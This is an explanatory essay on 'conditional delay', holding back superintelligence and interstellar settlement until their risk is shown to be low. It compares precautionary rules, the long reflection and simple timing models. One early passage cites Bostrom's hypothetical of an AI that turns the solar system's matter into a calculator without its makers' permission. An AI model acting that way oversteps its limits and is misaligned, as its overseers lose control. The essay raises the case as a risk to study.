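# Delaying technologies that could end humanity's future until their risk is shown to be low

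## What the proposal says and how it differs from a ban

Conditional delay is a proposed rule for technologies and choices that could end humanity's future or permanently fix its course. Under this rule, nobody adopts such a technology until people have assessed it and found either that the risk is low or that further delay would not reduce it, perhaps because somebody else is about to go ahead regardless. The finding that ends the delay is called the release condition. The two standard candidates for conditional delay are building superintelligence and settling other star systems. The idea has already reached politics. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

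Unlike a ban, the proposed delay has a release condition, which is that the technology's risk be shown to be low. While the delay lasts, it looks much like a ban and is easily mistaken for one. Much therefore depends on whether anyone can write a condition that is strict enough to protect people and still possible to meet.

### Existential risk and radical technology

Societies have mostly learned to handle dangerous inventions by using them and repairing what went wrong. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) identifies the hazards for which that method fails. It sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal), and calls a risk existential if it is both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Car theft, for example, is personal and endurable,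 while genocide is local and terminal. A world war fought with conventional weapons would be horrible but not existential, because humanity could eventually recover.

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) uses a shorter definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This covers extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and an inescapable dystopia. The two definitions are close enough to combine, so an existential risk is the risk of an event that kills humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential.

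Risk in Bostrom's sense depends on what people know, which matters for any rule based on a judgement of risk. Before the first atomic test, some physicists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but Bostrom counts it as an existential risk at the time because nobody could yet rule it out. An assessment can therefore sometimes lower a risk without changing the device. If the assessment instead finds that the device is dangerous, only a different design will help.

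A radical technology is a technology or choice whose adoption could cause an existential catastrophe or irreversibly determine the long-term future. The second condition covers choices that kill nobody. In an interview with Fitch, Ord gave the example of people leaving Earth. They would have to decide how to govern a growing number of planets, and a wrong decision could lose much of humanity's potential. He would leave such decisions to a "long reflection", a period of safety, perhaps centuries long, in which humanity works out what is valuable before taking irreversible steps.

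Definitions of superintelligence differ slightly in how capable the AI must be. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines it as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". An older definition, quoted in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), requires AI to greatly exceed the best humans in practically every intellectual field, including general wisdom and social skills. This is superintelligence in the full sense, and it is a stricter standard because a system could far outdo most people at most tasks and still do worse than the top specialists.

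Interstellar expansion means settling other star systems, or sending self-replicating machines to them, so that further settlement can follow from there. Writing in *Wired*, the engineer Joy (2000) described the usual design as probes that travel from star to star and copy themselves as they go. Some people had suggested these probes as an escape from dangers on Earth, but Joy doubted this would work because the settlers might well take the dangers with them.

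### Which step the rule holds back

Conditional delay applies to adoption, meaning the use of a technology. Research into how the technology would work and development of working versions can usually continue. They largely have to, because they provide the evidence needed to show that the risk is low.

These steps are easy to separate for interstellar expansion. Engineers could design a probe and test its parts close to Earth for decades before taking the irreversible step of launching a machine that can copy itself elsewhere. The steps are harder to separate for superintelligence. In Bostrom's 2002 example, a system's makers ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device to do so. A machine that powerful would not need its makers' permission to start, so the danger could come during development, before anyone had decided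 to adopt it.

Even research can have irreversible effects. Bostrom cites Australian scientists who were trying to design a contraceptive virus for mice and ended up with a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The work soon appeared in the open literature, and a published method can't be made secret again. It therefore seems better for the delay to start at the first irreversible step, whether that comes during research or later.

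Under staged adoption, people take up the technology in steps, and a review before each step can stop or reverse the process. This works only while reversal remains possible, so the order of the steps matters.

Bostrom's 2002 paper already contains a worked example of conditional delay, though not under that name. In this hypothetical case, a laboratory has just built an "assembler", a machine that can make a wide range of objects atom by atom, and dangerous self-copying devices are much easier to make with it than any defence against them. Bostrom would have states restrict the uses of assemblers, under close monitoring, until reliable countermeasures are in place. He adds that this need not mean banning assemblers. He also accepts the use of force against countries that refuse to join.

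### Transition risk and state risk

Whether delay helps depends on how a risk behaves over time. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* with the distinction between state and step risks that most writers now use. A state risk accumulates for as long as a situation lasts. Without a defence against asteroids, for example, the chance of a strike by 2030 is higher than the chance of one by 2029. State risks are a reason to hurry, because a defence that arrives a year sooner removes a year of exposure.

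A transition risk (the Forum's "step risk") is a one-off risk of going through a change, such as the launch of superintelligence. People face it only when the change begins, so postponing the launch does not increase it. Delay can help if the time is used to prepare, but ten years in which nobody learns anything would leave the risk unchanged. The Forum stresses that transition risks create no general presumption in favour of postponement.

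Nuclear weapons have posed both a one-time risk and a continuing one. The first test risked disaster if the physicists' calculations were wrong, and the arsenals built afterward have carried a risk of nuclear war every year since.

A conditional delay postpones a transition risk but prolongs exposure to state risks. If the yearly chance of catastrophe during the wait, the background hazard, is $h$, the chance over $n$ years is $1-(1-h)^n$. A hazard of 0.1 percent a year therefore adds up to about 4.9 percent over fifty years. In a hypothetical case, launching now carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and a successful launch would end the background hazard. If fifty years of work cut the launch risk to 2 percent, humanity's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 90 to about 93 percent. If the same work cuts the launch risk only to 7 percent, that chance falls to about 88 percent,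 so waiting would be a mistake.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the same comparison using a heart patient. Surgery carries a high risk of death on one day. Without surgery, the daily risk is small but adds up, though the patient may reasonably wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom's view of this balance for AI has changed. In 2002 he thought it desirable to get superintelligence early because it would help against other dangers. By the time of his later book, according to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 27*, he judged the state risks of waiting to be low compared with the transition risk from AI. Economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) use the same terms in *Existential Risk and Growth* and analyse the two kinds of risk separately.

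How bad it is to wait also depends on whose interests count. On a person-affecting view, only people who already exist matter, so their deaths during the delay are a strong reason against it. But if all future lives count, whoever they turn out to be, as on an impersonal view, a catastrophe that prevents those lives is worse than almost any delay.

### The precautionary principle and Sunstein's objection

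Conditional delay resembles the precautionary principle, which has been part of environmental law for decades and has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This form does not require anyone to prove that an activity is safe.

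Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, traces the strong form of the precautionary principle to the World Charter for Nature of 1982, under which activities "should not proceed" until their potential harms are fully understood. A meeting of environmentalists produced another version in 1998, the Wingspread Declaration, which puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Neither text is limited to serious or irreversible damage.

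Sunstein, a legal scholar, does not object to the weak form of the precautionary principle, but he argues that the strong form "forbids all courses of action, including inaction". For example, strict testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also stops them from getting some good ones. A country that gives up nuclear power will probably burn more coal.

In Sunstein's arsenic example, a tighter limit on arsenic in American drinking water would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved as few as six lives annually. Poorer people tend to die younger, and on a low-end estimate every $7 million of regulatory cost leads to one extra death, so the tighter limit could have caused nearly 30 deaths. Keeping the old limit might, at worst, have caused more than 100. Sunstein does not vouch for any of these figures. His argument requires only that each option has a worst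 case, so that a rule against running risks forbids both. Sunstein (2003) writes in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the strong principle "leads in no direction at all".

Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replied that shifting the burden of proof makes it clear to firms that they must research the risks of what they sell. Conditional delay shares this advantage, but shifting the burden does not by itself settle how to choose between two dangerous options.

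If the rule is limited to existential risks, costs such as delayed medicines and more expensive water do not trigger it, because they are serious but do not threaten humanity's whole future. In many cases, the rule then supports only one course of action. Sunstein himself left room for a revised principle that requires careful attention to low-probability catastrophes and weighs the various risks against each other. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, offers a sliding scale that fits this narrower rule, in which the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

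The answer is only partial, because inaction sometimes carries existential risk too. If superintelligence could prevent a nuclear war or an engineered plague that would otherwise end civilisation, a rule against existential risk again forbids both building it and delaying it, and somebody has to estimate which danger is larger.

Far-fetched threats are another problem for conditional delay. The sociologist Steve Fuller, writing for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, likened the idea of existential risk to Pascal's wager, in which an enormous stake makes up for a tiny probability. Without a threshold of plausibility, anyone with a frightening enough story could halt any technology. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists how plausible a threat has to be among the open questions, and conditional delay needs an answer as much as the precautionary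 principle does.

### Four rules compared

The natural opposite of precaution is permission by default. Its best-known statement, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), grew out of a summit of the transhumanist Extropy Institute. It places the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology, and it allows restrictions only where the possible harm is both probable and severe. It also contains something close to a release condition, under which whoever imposes a restriction should set a trigger for revisiting it. But it gives "known and proven threats" priority over hypothetical ones, which is a problem for existential risks because there can be no past cases to prove them.

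Ordinary cost-benefit analysis has no default for or against delay. Sunstein (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making*, recommends it as the principled alternative to precaution. Bostrom's 2026 paper in effect applies this kind of analysis to superintelligence from a person-affecting perspective, and it often finds a high probability of catastrophe acceptable. An analyst who gave full weight to future generations could reach the opposite conclusion from the same probabilities.

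A blanket ban is the strictest option. Joy called his version "relinquishment". He wanted to limit the development of technologies he considered too dangerous, namely genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". IATP reported that his precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons.

| Rule | Scope | Who bears the burden of proof | What ends the restriction | What stays allowed meanwhile |
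|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission by default (the proactionary principle) | All technology | Those who want to restrict | A review set in advance | Everything, apart from proportionate limits on probable and severe harms |
| Ordinary cost-benefit analysis | Any activity or regulation | Neither side; the estimates decide | New estimates that tip the balance | Whatever yields more benefit than cost |
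| Conditional delay | Radical technologies only | Those who want to adopt | A finding that the risk is low, or that waiting no longer reduces it | Research and development short of an irreversible step; all other technology |
| Blanket ban (relinquishment) | Whole fields that seem too dangerous | No proof of safety would count | Only repeal | Work outside the field |

Joy's critics objected to the breadth of his proposal. Ray Kurzweil, in Communications of the ACM, granted that relinquishment "at the right level" was a responsible answer to real dangers, but thought it untenable to give up a whole field such as nanotechnology. Max More, a founder of the Extropy Institute, called global relinquishment unrealistic in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*. Conditional delay avoids part of this criticism because it leaves most research alone. But Bostrom's point from 2002, that no ban on a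 commercially attractive technology is likely to be watertight, also applies to a delay for as long as it lasts.

Bostrom also preferred delay because a permanent halt to technological development would itself be an existential disaster by his definition, since humanity would never reach most of its potential. A ban on a single field would not necessarily be as harmful, but a permanent ban on superintelligence might come fairly close if a large part of the best possible future depends on it.

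### Release conditions that nobody can meet

A proposal that reads like a ban may be a delay. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon, propose a treaty with no end date against building it. But Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building it eventually, after a presumably very long wait.

The proposed delay would amount to a ban if a technology could be released only once it was shown to carry zero risk. The same problem arises in food regulation. *The Precautionary Principle* argues that regulators who want proof that a new ingredient is safe can end up demanding evidence for the "absence of harm" that leaves no uncertainty, which no study can supply. Sunstein likewise wrote of a burden of proof "that cannot be met".

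With radical technologies, it is easy to accidentally set a condition that can never be met. Ord told Fitch that one might need a thousand trials, ten of them with bad outcomes, to establish a 1 percent chance by experiment. Nobody would be left to run another trial after an existential catastrophe, so requiring a record of safe use cannot work. The evidence has to come from other sources, such as physical calculations or tests of weaker versions. Ord also saw the opposite danger, that institutions convinced they must never fail even once will "protectively overreach" and shrink humanity's future in another way.

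The other release condition is that waiting no longer reduces the risk. Taken literally, this would allow the release of a technology whose risk had stuck at 50 percent. That makes sense only if the technology is coming anyway, or if going without it is at least as dangerous. Otherwise it is right to keep waiting, possibly for ever. Even in Bostrom's 2026 model, where it is usually best to launch within years, it is best never to launch when the initial risk is extremely high and safety work makes no progress.

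A delay can become permanent in good faith if the evidence never shows that the risk is low. That differs from a condition that no evidence could satisfy. A fairly simple way to tell them apart is to ask those who propose the condition to describe, before the assessment starts, a result that would lead them to approve the technology.

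## The ethical argument: what delay costs and what a mistake costs

Even a release condition that somebody could meet might take decades or centuries to satisfy. The main argument for accepting such a long wait compares what humanity gives up by starting late with what it would give up by ruining its future. The argument takes the impersonal view, on which all future lives count, and has four premises:

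1. Humanity's future could be vast.
2. An existential catastrophe would be permanent.
3. A delay loses only a tiny share of that future.
4. Waiting lowers the overall risk of catastrophe, at least slightly.

If all four premises are true, even a small reduction in risk is worth a long delay. The fourth is the hardest to defend, because delay can itself be dangerous.

### Why a vast future favours safety over speed

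The best-known version of the argument, in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), starts with a point that seems to favour hurrying. Stars are giving off unused energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support people. Bostrom estimated the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which has roughly $10^{13}$ stars. If machines around each star could perform $10^{42}$ operations a second, and a human mind needs about $10^{17}$, the supercluster could run $10^{38}$ simulated minds at once. Each century of delay therefore loses about $10^{38}$ lives. Even counting only biological humans, at ten billion per star, Bostrom estimated that every second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

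Bostrom concluded from these numbers that reducing existential risk matters more than haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. We can reconstruct this figure by assuming that the usable future lasts at least a billion years and that its value is spread evenly over that time. A delay of 10 million years would then lose at most 1 percent of the value.

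Bostrom addressed the paper to utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, but the reasoning also works for other people who accept that a good life is worth just as much however many other good lives there are and whenever it is lived. Somewhat weaker versions of these assumptions lead to the same result.

The two losses are so unequal because losing humanity's potential is permanent. Ord describes it as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". If humanity starts a thousand years late, it still gets everything that comes after. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord adds that the value of bringing progress forward does not grow with the length of humanity's future, whereas the value of reducing existential risk does. A fixed delay therefore matters less by comparison the longer that future could be.

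### The cost of waiting in numbers

The universe is expanding, and every year some galaxies pass beyond the reach of anything that could leave Earth. Ord concluded that this does not justify a rush to develop intergalactic travel, because the loss is only "about one part in five billion" a year. In an online exchange, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a rougher figure of about a billionth of the future's value per year of delay.

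The trade-off is simple to write down. Let $r_0$ be the risk of catastrophe from going ahead now, $r_1$ the risk after waiting $n$ years, and $c$ the share of the future lost each year. Leaving aside any danger during the wait, waiting is better when

$$(1-r_1)(1-cn) > 1-r_0$$

When the risks and the loss are small, this means roughly that $r_0-r_1$ must exceed $cn$. At Ord's rate, the loss from a 1,000-year delay is one part in five million, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 0.00002 of a percentage point. At Christiano's rate, the threshold is one in a million. Bostrom's reduction in risk of a single percentage point would justify a delay of about 50 million years at Ord's rate.

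These figures measure only lost resources. They leave out the deaths of people who might have lived longer with better technology, and they depend on the assumption that another galaxy's resources stay valuable however many galaxies humanity already has. If value has an upper limit that a happy population on a few planets could approach, the lost galaxies matter even less, but interstellar expansion also matters less, because its main attraction is the extra resources.

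### When the wait itself is dangerous

The inequality also leaves out the background hazard. Including it means multiplying the left-hand side by $(1-h)^n$, where $h$ is the yearly hazard as before, and this factor soon has a larger effect than the lost galaxies. Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold* reports an estimate of the natural part of this hazard. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used evidence about the age of our species to put the chance of natural extinction at no more than 1 in 14,000 a year, and probably below 1 in 87,000. The last column of the table uses the lower figure.

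| Length of wait | Share of the future lost at Ord's rate | Share lost at Christiano's rate | Chance of extinction at 1 in 87,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 20 million | 0.06% |
| 1,000 years | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 1 million | 1.1% |
| 10,000 years | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 11% |
| 1 million years | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 | over 99.99% |

A natural extinction risk of 1 in 87,000 per year is more than 57,000 times the share of galaxies that Ord estimates we lose each year. The actual natural risk may be much lower, and a civilisation capable of interstellar flight could presumably deflect an asteroid. Human-made dangers are a bigger worry. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe this century at one in six. If that rate continued, humanity would have about a 16 percent chance of surviving a thousand-year wait. A delay would postpone the part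 of this danger that comes from AI, but engineered pandemics and nuclear war would remain threats.

Bostrom's figure of 10 million years is therefore best read as a measure of how much delay a reduction in risk is worth. Actually waiting that long would be a terrible idea unless the background hazard had fallen almost to zero.

Persistent danger also undermines the first premise. Ord calculates in *The Precipice* that a constant risk of 1 percent a century would give humanity another 100 centuries on average. That is far less than the billions of years in Bostrom's argument, and a thousand-year wait would use up about a tenth of it. If the risk instead shrank by a tenth every century, humanity would have a better than 90 percent chance of never suffering a catastrophe. So the expected future is vast only if people can keep reducing the risk.

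Delay can also lengthen the future. Ord makes this argument in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. If humanity's history ends on a fixed date, such as when the sun burns out, and all progress slows by a year, humanity loses a year at the highest quality of life it would have reached. But progress might itself bring the end, perhaps through an invention that kills everyone soon after its discovery. In that case, slowing progress by a year would postpone the end by a year, and humanity would gain a good year without losing anything.

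Ord does not judge which ending is more likely. He compares cases in which all progress moves together, whereas a conditional delay holds back only the dangerous inventions. Such a delay would keep most of the benefits of progress under either ending, provided that other fields can advance without the delayed one.

### Option value

A delay can also be worthwhile when nobody's survival is at stake, because humanity can still make an irreversible choice later if it postpones it now. The value of keeping a choice open is called option value.

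In a hypothetical case, humanity must choose between two plans for governing other star systems. The wrong plan would forfeit half of the future's value, and the best available judgement is that one plan has a 60 percent chance of being right. Choosing that plan now would secure 80 percent of the possible value on average, while waiting until the answer is known would secure almost all of it. Even if a thousand years of study raised the odds only from 60 to 61 percent, the expected gain would be half a percentage point of the possible value, roughly 30,000 times the value lost by waiting at Ord's rate.

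The philosopher William MacAskill makes the same case without numbers. In a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he argued that nobody knows enough about the best possible future to aim directly for it, and that making today's best guesses permanent would also make permanent the errors that people cannot yet see.

Laws can keep options open without stopping everything. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi suggest an explicit temporary ban on settling or acquiring resources in space, and clauses requiring major treaties on space or the rights of digital minds to be approved again. They are concerned about lock-in, an event that makes some distribution of power, values or institutions effectively permanent.

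Option value favours delay only if people learn something useful in the meantime and can still make the choice later. Waiting can be irreversible too, since countries may lose the chance to agree on rules for space once one of them has a commanding lead.

### The long reflection

Ord and MacAskill built a strategy for humanity around this idea of keeping options open. In Ord's version, humanity first reaches "existential security", where existential risk is low and stays low. It then undertakes the long reflection, and only after that tries to achieve its potential. People would need to be reasonably confident in the broad shape of their aims before each step that might lock in the long-term future, but they would not have to settle every moral question first.

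Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes MacAskill's description at length. In it, humanity has reduced extinction risk to practically nothing and has far better technology and scientific knowledge than today. Perhaps 10 billion people then spend 10,000 years debating what is valuable, without travelling to other stars or building civilisation in one particular direction. MacAskill considers 10,000 years a trivial delay if humanity may last for billions of years. The encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* lists other proposed lengths, from Ord's suggestion of centuries to a million years.

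Past moral errors are the main reason for reflecting so long. MacAskill's example is Aristotle, who thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery. *For A Deep Reflection* (2026) argues that space settlers might have taken slavery with them if they had left a few hundred years ago, and might take factory farming if they left today. It would be surprising if the present generation were the first to have made no serious moral mistakes.

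Humanity has to make itself secure before it spends a long time debating its future, because the existing risk continues during the debate. At a risk of 1 percent a century, humanity would have only about a 37 percent chance of surviving 10,000 years of debate.

The long reflection is a form of conditional delay that would end once people had worked out what is ultimately valuable. Nobody can specify that answer in advance, the way engineers can specify what would count as a safe probe. Stocker doubts that there is a single answer, noting that classical and Christian ideals have resisted reconciliation for two thousand years. He also asks why people who could sustain such a project for 10,000 years would ever want to stop. A workable version would probably need a narrower question, such as whether a particular settlement plan would prevent later generations from correcting it.

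MacAskill has since moved to a more general idea. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines a "viatopia" as a halfway stage from which society is likely to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. The long reflection is one possible viatopia. A viatopia might have very low catastrophic risk, keep many futures possible and help better arguments win out over time. The idea is less demanding than the long reflection because society need not pause. It is also less definite because the essay offers only a provisional list of features and no test for when an irreversible step may go ahead.

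### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the long reflection is a spectacularly bad idea. Many changes in ordinary life would be enormously difficult to reverse. They come from millions of small local choices in the same direction, which can add up to a different society within a few decades. Preventing such changes for centuries would require far more control over life than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic. Hanson argues that this much control would amount to a world government.

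He also expects the arrangement to change the people who live under it. They would get used to a static world of discussion and might come to regard it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every attempt. The reflection might then last forever, which would fix humanity's long-term future, the outcome it was meant to avoid.

Hanson's objection is strong against a complete halt to irreversible change, but Ord seems to want something looser. According to *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord has explained that he did not intend an exact proposal, and freezing progress for a thousand years is not tenable. In *The Precipice*, he guesses that the world could reach existential security with only the binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. Christiano suggests another way to avoid a freeze, which requires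 AI systems that people can already trust. These systems would compete on people's behalf and defend their interests while people deliberate at their own pace.

Hanson himself accepts that people might slow change in a few narrow areas, for a limited time, to think about especially important actions. This is close to conditional delay, which holds back listed technologies and leaves the rest of society free to change. The veto problem remains, so the rules for ending a delay should be in place before it starts and should not require unanimity.

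A narrow delay could still need intrusive enforcement, and MacAskill and Assadi show how to count that cost. In their hypothetical case, terrorists with advanced bioweapons create a 1 percent risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but its authoritarian control would make the future 5 percent less valuable at all later times. For any action $x$, compared with a baseline $b$, *Beyond Existential Risk* divides the change in expected value into two parts:

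$$\Delta EV_x = (P_x-P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x-K_b)$$

Here $P$ is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and $K$ is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. If the uncontrolled future is worth 100, the world government adds 1 point by preventing extinction and subtracts 5 by making the surviving future worse, so humanity is 4 points better off accepting the risk from the terrorists. Someone following a rule to minimize existential risk alone would still choose the world government.

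A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about the paper, replied that most lock-ins with predictable long-term effects would leave the future less than a tenth as good as it could have been. If so, those lock-ins would themselves count as existential catastrophes, and following the simple rule would usually be right. Even so, the example applies to delay. If a pause in building superintelligence required permanent worldwide surveillance, the surveillance could do more harm than the pause prevented. Temporary enforcement would do much less harm, as long as it really ended.

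### Irreversible choices on the way to safety

Stocker raises a different objection, that the long reflection comes in the wrong order. Humanity is supposed to reach safety first and make its irreversible choices later. But eliminating the risk of nuclear war might require a global government or a single dominant power, and the reflection was meant to examine such political orders before humanity adopted one. MacAskill also imagines that people might have enhanced their own intelligence before the reflection begins, which would be another momentous choice made too early.

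The same problem affects the people who would live through the reflection. Ten thousand years is about 500 generations, most of whom would give up benefits for descendants they would never meet. Longer lives might make the sacrifice more attractive, but Stocker observes that whether to extend lifespans that far is again a question the reflection ought to settle.

This objection shows that humanity cannot postpone every irreversible choice, but such choices differ in how urgent they are and how hard they are to undo. A treaty with an expiry date restricts the future less than a permanent world government does, and people can improve defences against pandemics without deciding what human nature should become. When two measures would make the world about equally safe, option value is a reason to choose the one that is easier to reverse. Stocker may be right that some dangers leave no such choice,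 and in those cases people have to decide using the ethics they already have.

### Superintelligence as an adviser

A reflection might not need to be long if machines could do most of the thinking. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker uses an estimate that all the humans who have ever lived performed about $10^{36}$ mental operations, while a planet-sized computer could perform $10^{42}$ every second. The newer *For A Deep Reflection* makes the more modest prediction that, at some point, reflection with AI assistance could achieve more in a few years than humans alone could in a thousand. Waiting a few years would involve less exposure to the background hazard than a longer delay, and would be much easier to sustain politically.

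Stocker replies that people would still have to build such a computer first, and that they might set themselves on a path to dystopia in the meantime. For example, humanity cannot use a superintelligence to decide whether to build the first one, though weaker AI systems could help with that decision. A safe superintelligence could also advise on later choices, such as how to settle other star systems, which is a reason to develop it before settling them.

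Bentham's Bulldog (2026) goes further in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, arguing that AI could become wiser and more virtuous than people and should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. On this view, there should first be strong evidence that the systems have no hidden aims. The systems should have stable preferences but remain willing to change their values for good reasons. They should also have done well at lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and have spent a period advising humans on major decisions.

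This is staged adoption with a release condition at the end. People could check a record of running companies, but moral judgement is harder to test. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether the systems are better at philosophy than the best humans, but philosophers disagree about the answers and might mistake persuasive arguments for correct ones.

More thought may also not lead to better ethics. A contributor to the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction* argued that what people mean by "ethics" probably differs from what their favourite method of reflection would produce. A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* worried that errors accumulate in long chains of reasoning that nobody checks against experience, and concluded that people should reflect while they expand. That is sensible for reversible steps, such as a base on Mars, but it works badly for self-replicating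 probes, which would be impossible to recall by the time anyone learned from them.

### If the future would be bad, or only existing people count

Bostrom assumed that future lives would be worth living and called this a weak assumption. *A counterargument to the argument of astronomical waste* disputes it, arguing that humans thrive only in particular conditions and that technology changes those conditions faster than people learn to manage it. The essay concludes that nobody can forecast the quality of the future, not that it will be bad. In a *Discussion Thread* (2025) on the EA Forum, one participant judged the future's value to be positive "but not robustly so". Spreading happiness to the stars seemed to them little harder than spreading at all, but they found the historical record ambiguous.

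If the future would contain more suffering than happiness, the inequality above reverses, and making humanity's survival more likely makes the expected outcome worse. There would still be a case for delaying interstellar expansion, because delay would postpone the spread of suffering and give people time to improve the future before they expanded to many star systems. For someone unsure whether the future is good, having time to improve it may be the best reason to wait.

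Bostrom recognised in *Astronomical Waste* that the argument also changes on a person-affecting view. If nobody alive today will live to benefit from space settlement, a sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each living person on average, a huge disaster but one comparable with hunger and disease. If advanced technology could instead keep some people alive today living indefinitely, they have a strong reason to want it soon, and they must weigh the risk of dying of old age against that of a catastrophe.

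On the person-affecting view, future lives give almost no reason to choose one policy over another, even if one would lead to a flourishing civilisation and the other to a miserable one, a consequence Bostrom mentions in a footnote. This is because any large policy affects which sperm meets which egg, and so changes who will be born. Hardly any future person would be better or worse off because of the policy, since without it that person would not exist. Many people will find this consequence hard to accept, but they can reject the person-affecting view and still think that the deaths of living people count for something. The length of a justified delay then depends on how fast safety work reduces the risk and how many people die in the meantime.

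## Mathematical models of when to go ahead

Mathematical models of timing are used to find the launch date with the highest chance of a good outcome, given how fast safety work lowers the risk of a launch and how high the background hazard is. Nobody has measured either rate for superintelligence, so the dates deserve little trust. The models are more useful for working out which assumptions imply waiting a few months, a few decades or forever.

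### The simplest model

The most basic timing model, which Bostrom credits to Binder (2021), has a single decision-maker who chooses when to launch. Suppose that a launch today would end in catastrophe with probability $P_0$, and that safety work removes the remaining risk at a steady rate $k$ per year. After $t$ years the risk is

$$P(t)=P_0e^{-kt}$$

Somebody also has to survive until then. Let $m$ be the background hazard (the earlier $h$, renamed because it will sometimes mean ordinary mortality). The chance of surviving the wait and then launching successfully is

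$$V(t)=e^{-mt}\,(1-P(t))$$

Another year of safety work lowers the launch risk by about $kP$. Another year of exposure costs about $m(1-P)$, because dying during the wait makes a difference only if the launch would have gone well. While the launch risk is high, the benefit of waiting exceeds the cost. The benefit shrinks as the risk falls, and $V$ peaks when the two are equal, at $kP=m(1-P)$. Rearranging gives the best risk at which to launch:

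$$P^*=\frac{m}{m+k}$$

It takes $\frac{1}{k}\ln(P_0/P^*)$ years to get there. If the risk is below $P^*$ to begin with, the best choice is to launch at once.

Suppose the risk is 50 percent today and $k=0.1$ per year. The average living person has about 40 years left, so the hazard is about 1 in 40 a year. The other two rows of the table are for the survival of humanity as a whole, first with a hazard of 0.1 percent a year and then with only the natural extinction risk of 1 in 87,000 a year.

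| Whose survival counts | Yearly hazard | Best risk at launch | Best wait | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An average living person | 2.5% | 20% | 9 years | 64% |
| Humanity | 0.1% | 1% | 39 years | 95% |
| Humanity, natural hazards only | 0.0011% | 0.011% | 84 years | 99.9% |

All three rows describe the same machine and the same safety work, yet the risk that counts as low enough ranges from one in five to about one in 8,700. No date in the middle suits everyone. Launching after 39 years would give the average person alive today only a 37 percent chance of living to see it succeed, worse than the 50 percent from launching immediately. Launching after nine years would give humanity a 79 percent chance when it could have had 95 percent.

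The acceptable risk also depends on how much waiting reduces it. If safety work removed only 1 percent of the remaining risk per year, the best risk for humanity in the middle row would rise from 1 to 9 percent, and reaching it would take 170 years. For the average person, the threshold would be 71 percent, so launching at 50 percent would already be acceptable. A fixed limit, such as 1 percent, can therefore be too strict in one case and too lax in another. In this model, the risk is low enough exactly when waiting no longer helps, so the two release conditions are the same.

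Estimates of the hazard to humanity are rough. In an early model of the same trade-off, GiveWell, a charity evaluator, used a survey of participants at a conference of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their median estimate was a 19 percent chance of human extinction by 2100, of which 5 percentage points came from advanced AI. The other 14 points, spread evenly over the 85 years from 2015, come to nearly 0.2 percent a year. With that hazard, the best time to launch is when the risk from launching has fallen to a little under 2 percent, which takes about 34 years. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* uses no formula but likewise concludes that delay tends to reduce total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others, and to increase it otherwise.

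A government might consider only its own survival. If it feared a war with a 1 percent chance per year of destroying it, its best plan would be to launch after 17 years, at a risk of 9 percent, even though the best plan for humanity would be to wait 22 years longer.

The model favours launching by assuming that a successful superintelligence removes the background hazard completely and that the hazard never falls without one. Under the second assumption, something eventually kills everyone, so almost any gamble is better than waiting forever. If treaties, vaccines or better government could make the world safe instead, the case for an eventual launch would rest on the other benefits of superintelligence.

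### Bostrom's heart patient

The first row of the table is close to the case that Bostrom examines at length. Some people liken building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom replies that it is more like heart surgery, because refusing it would not keep people safe in the way that refusing to play roulette does. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly of disease and ageing, and everyone now alive will die within some decades unless medicine improves enormously. Bostrom expects superintelligence to bring that improvement.

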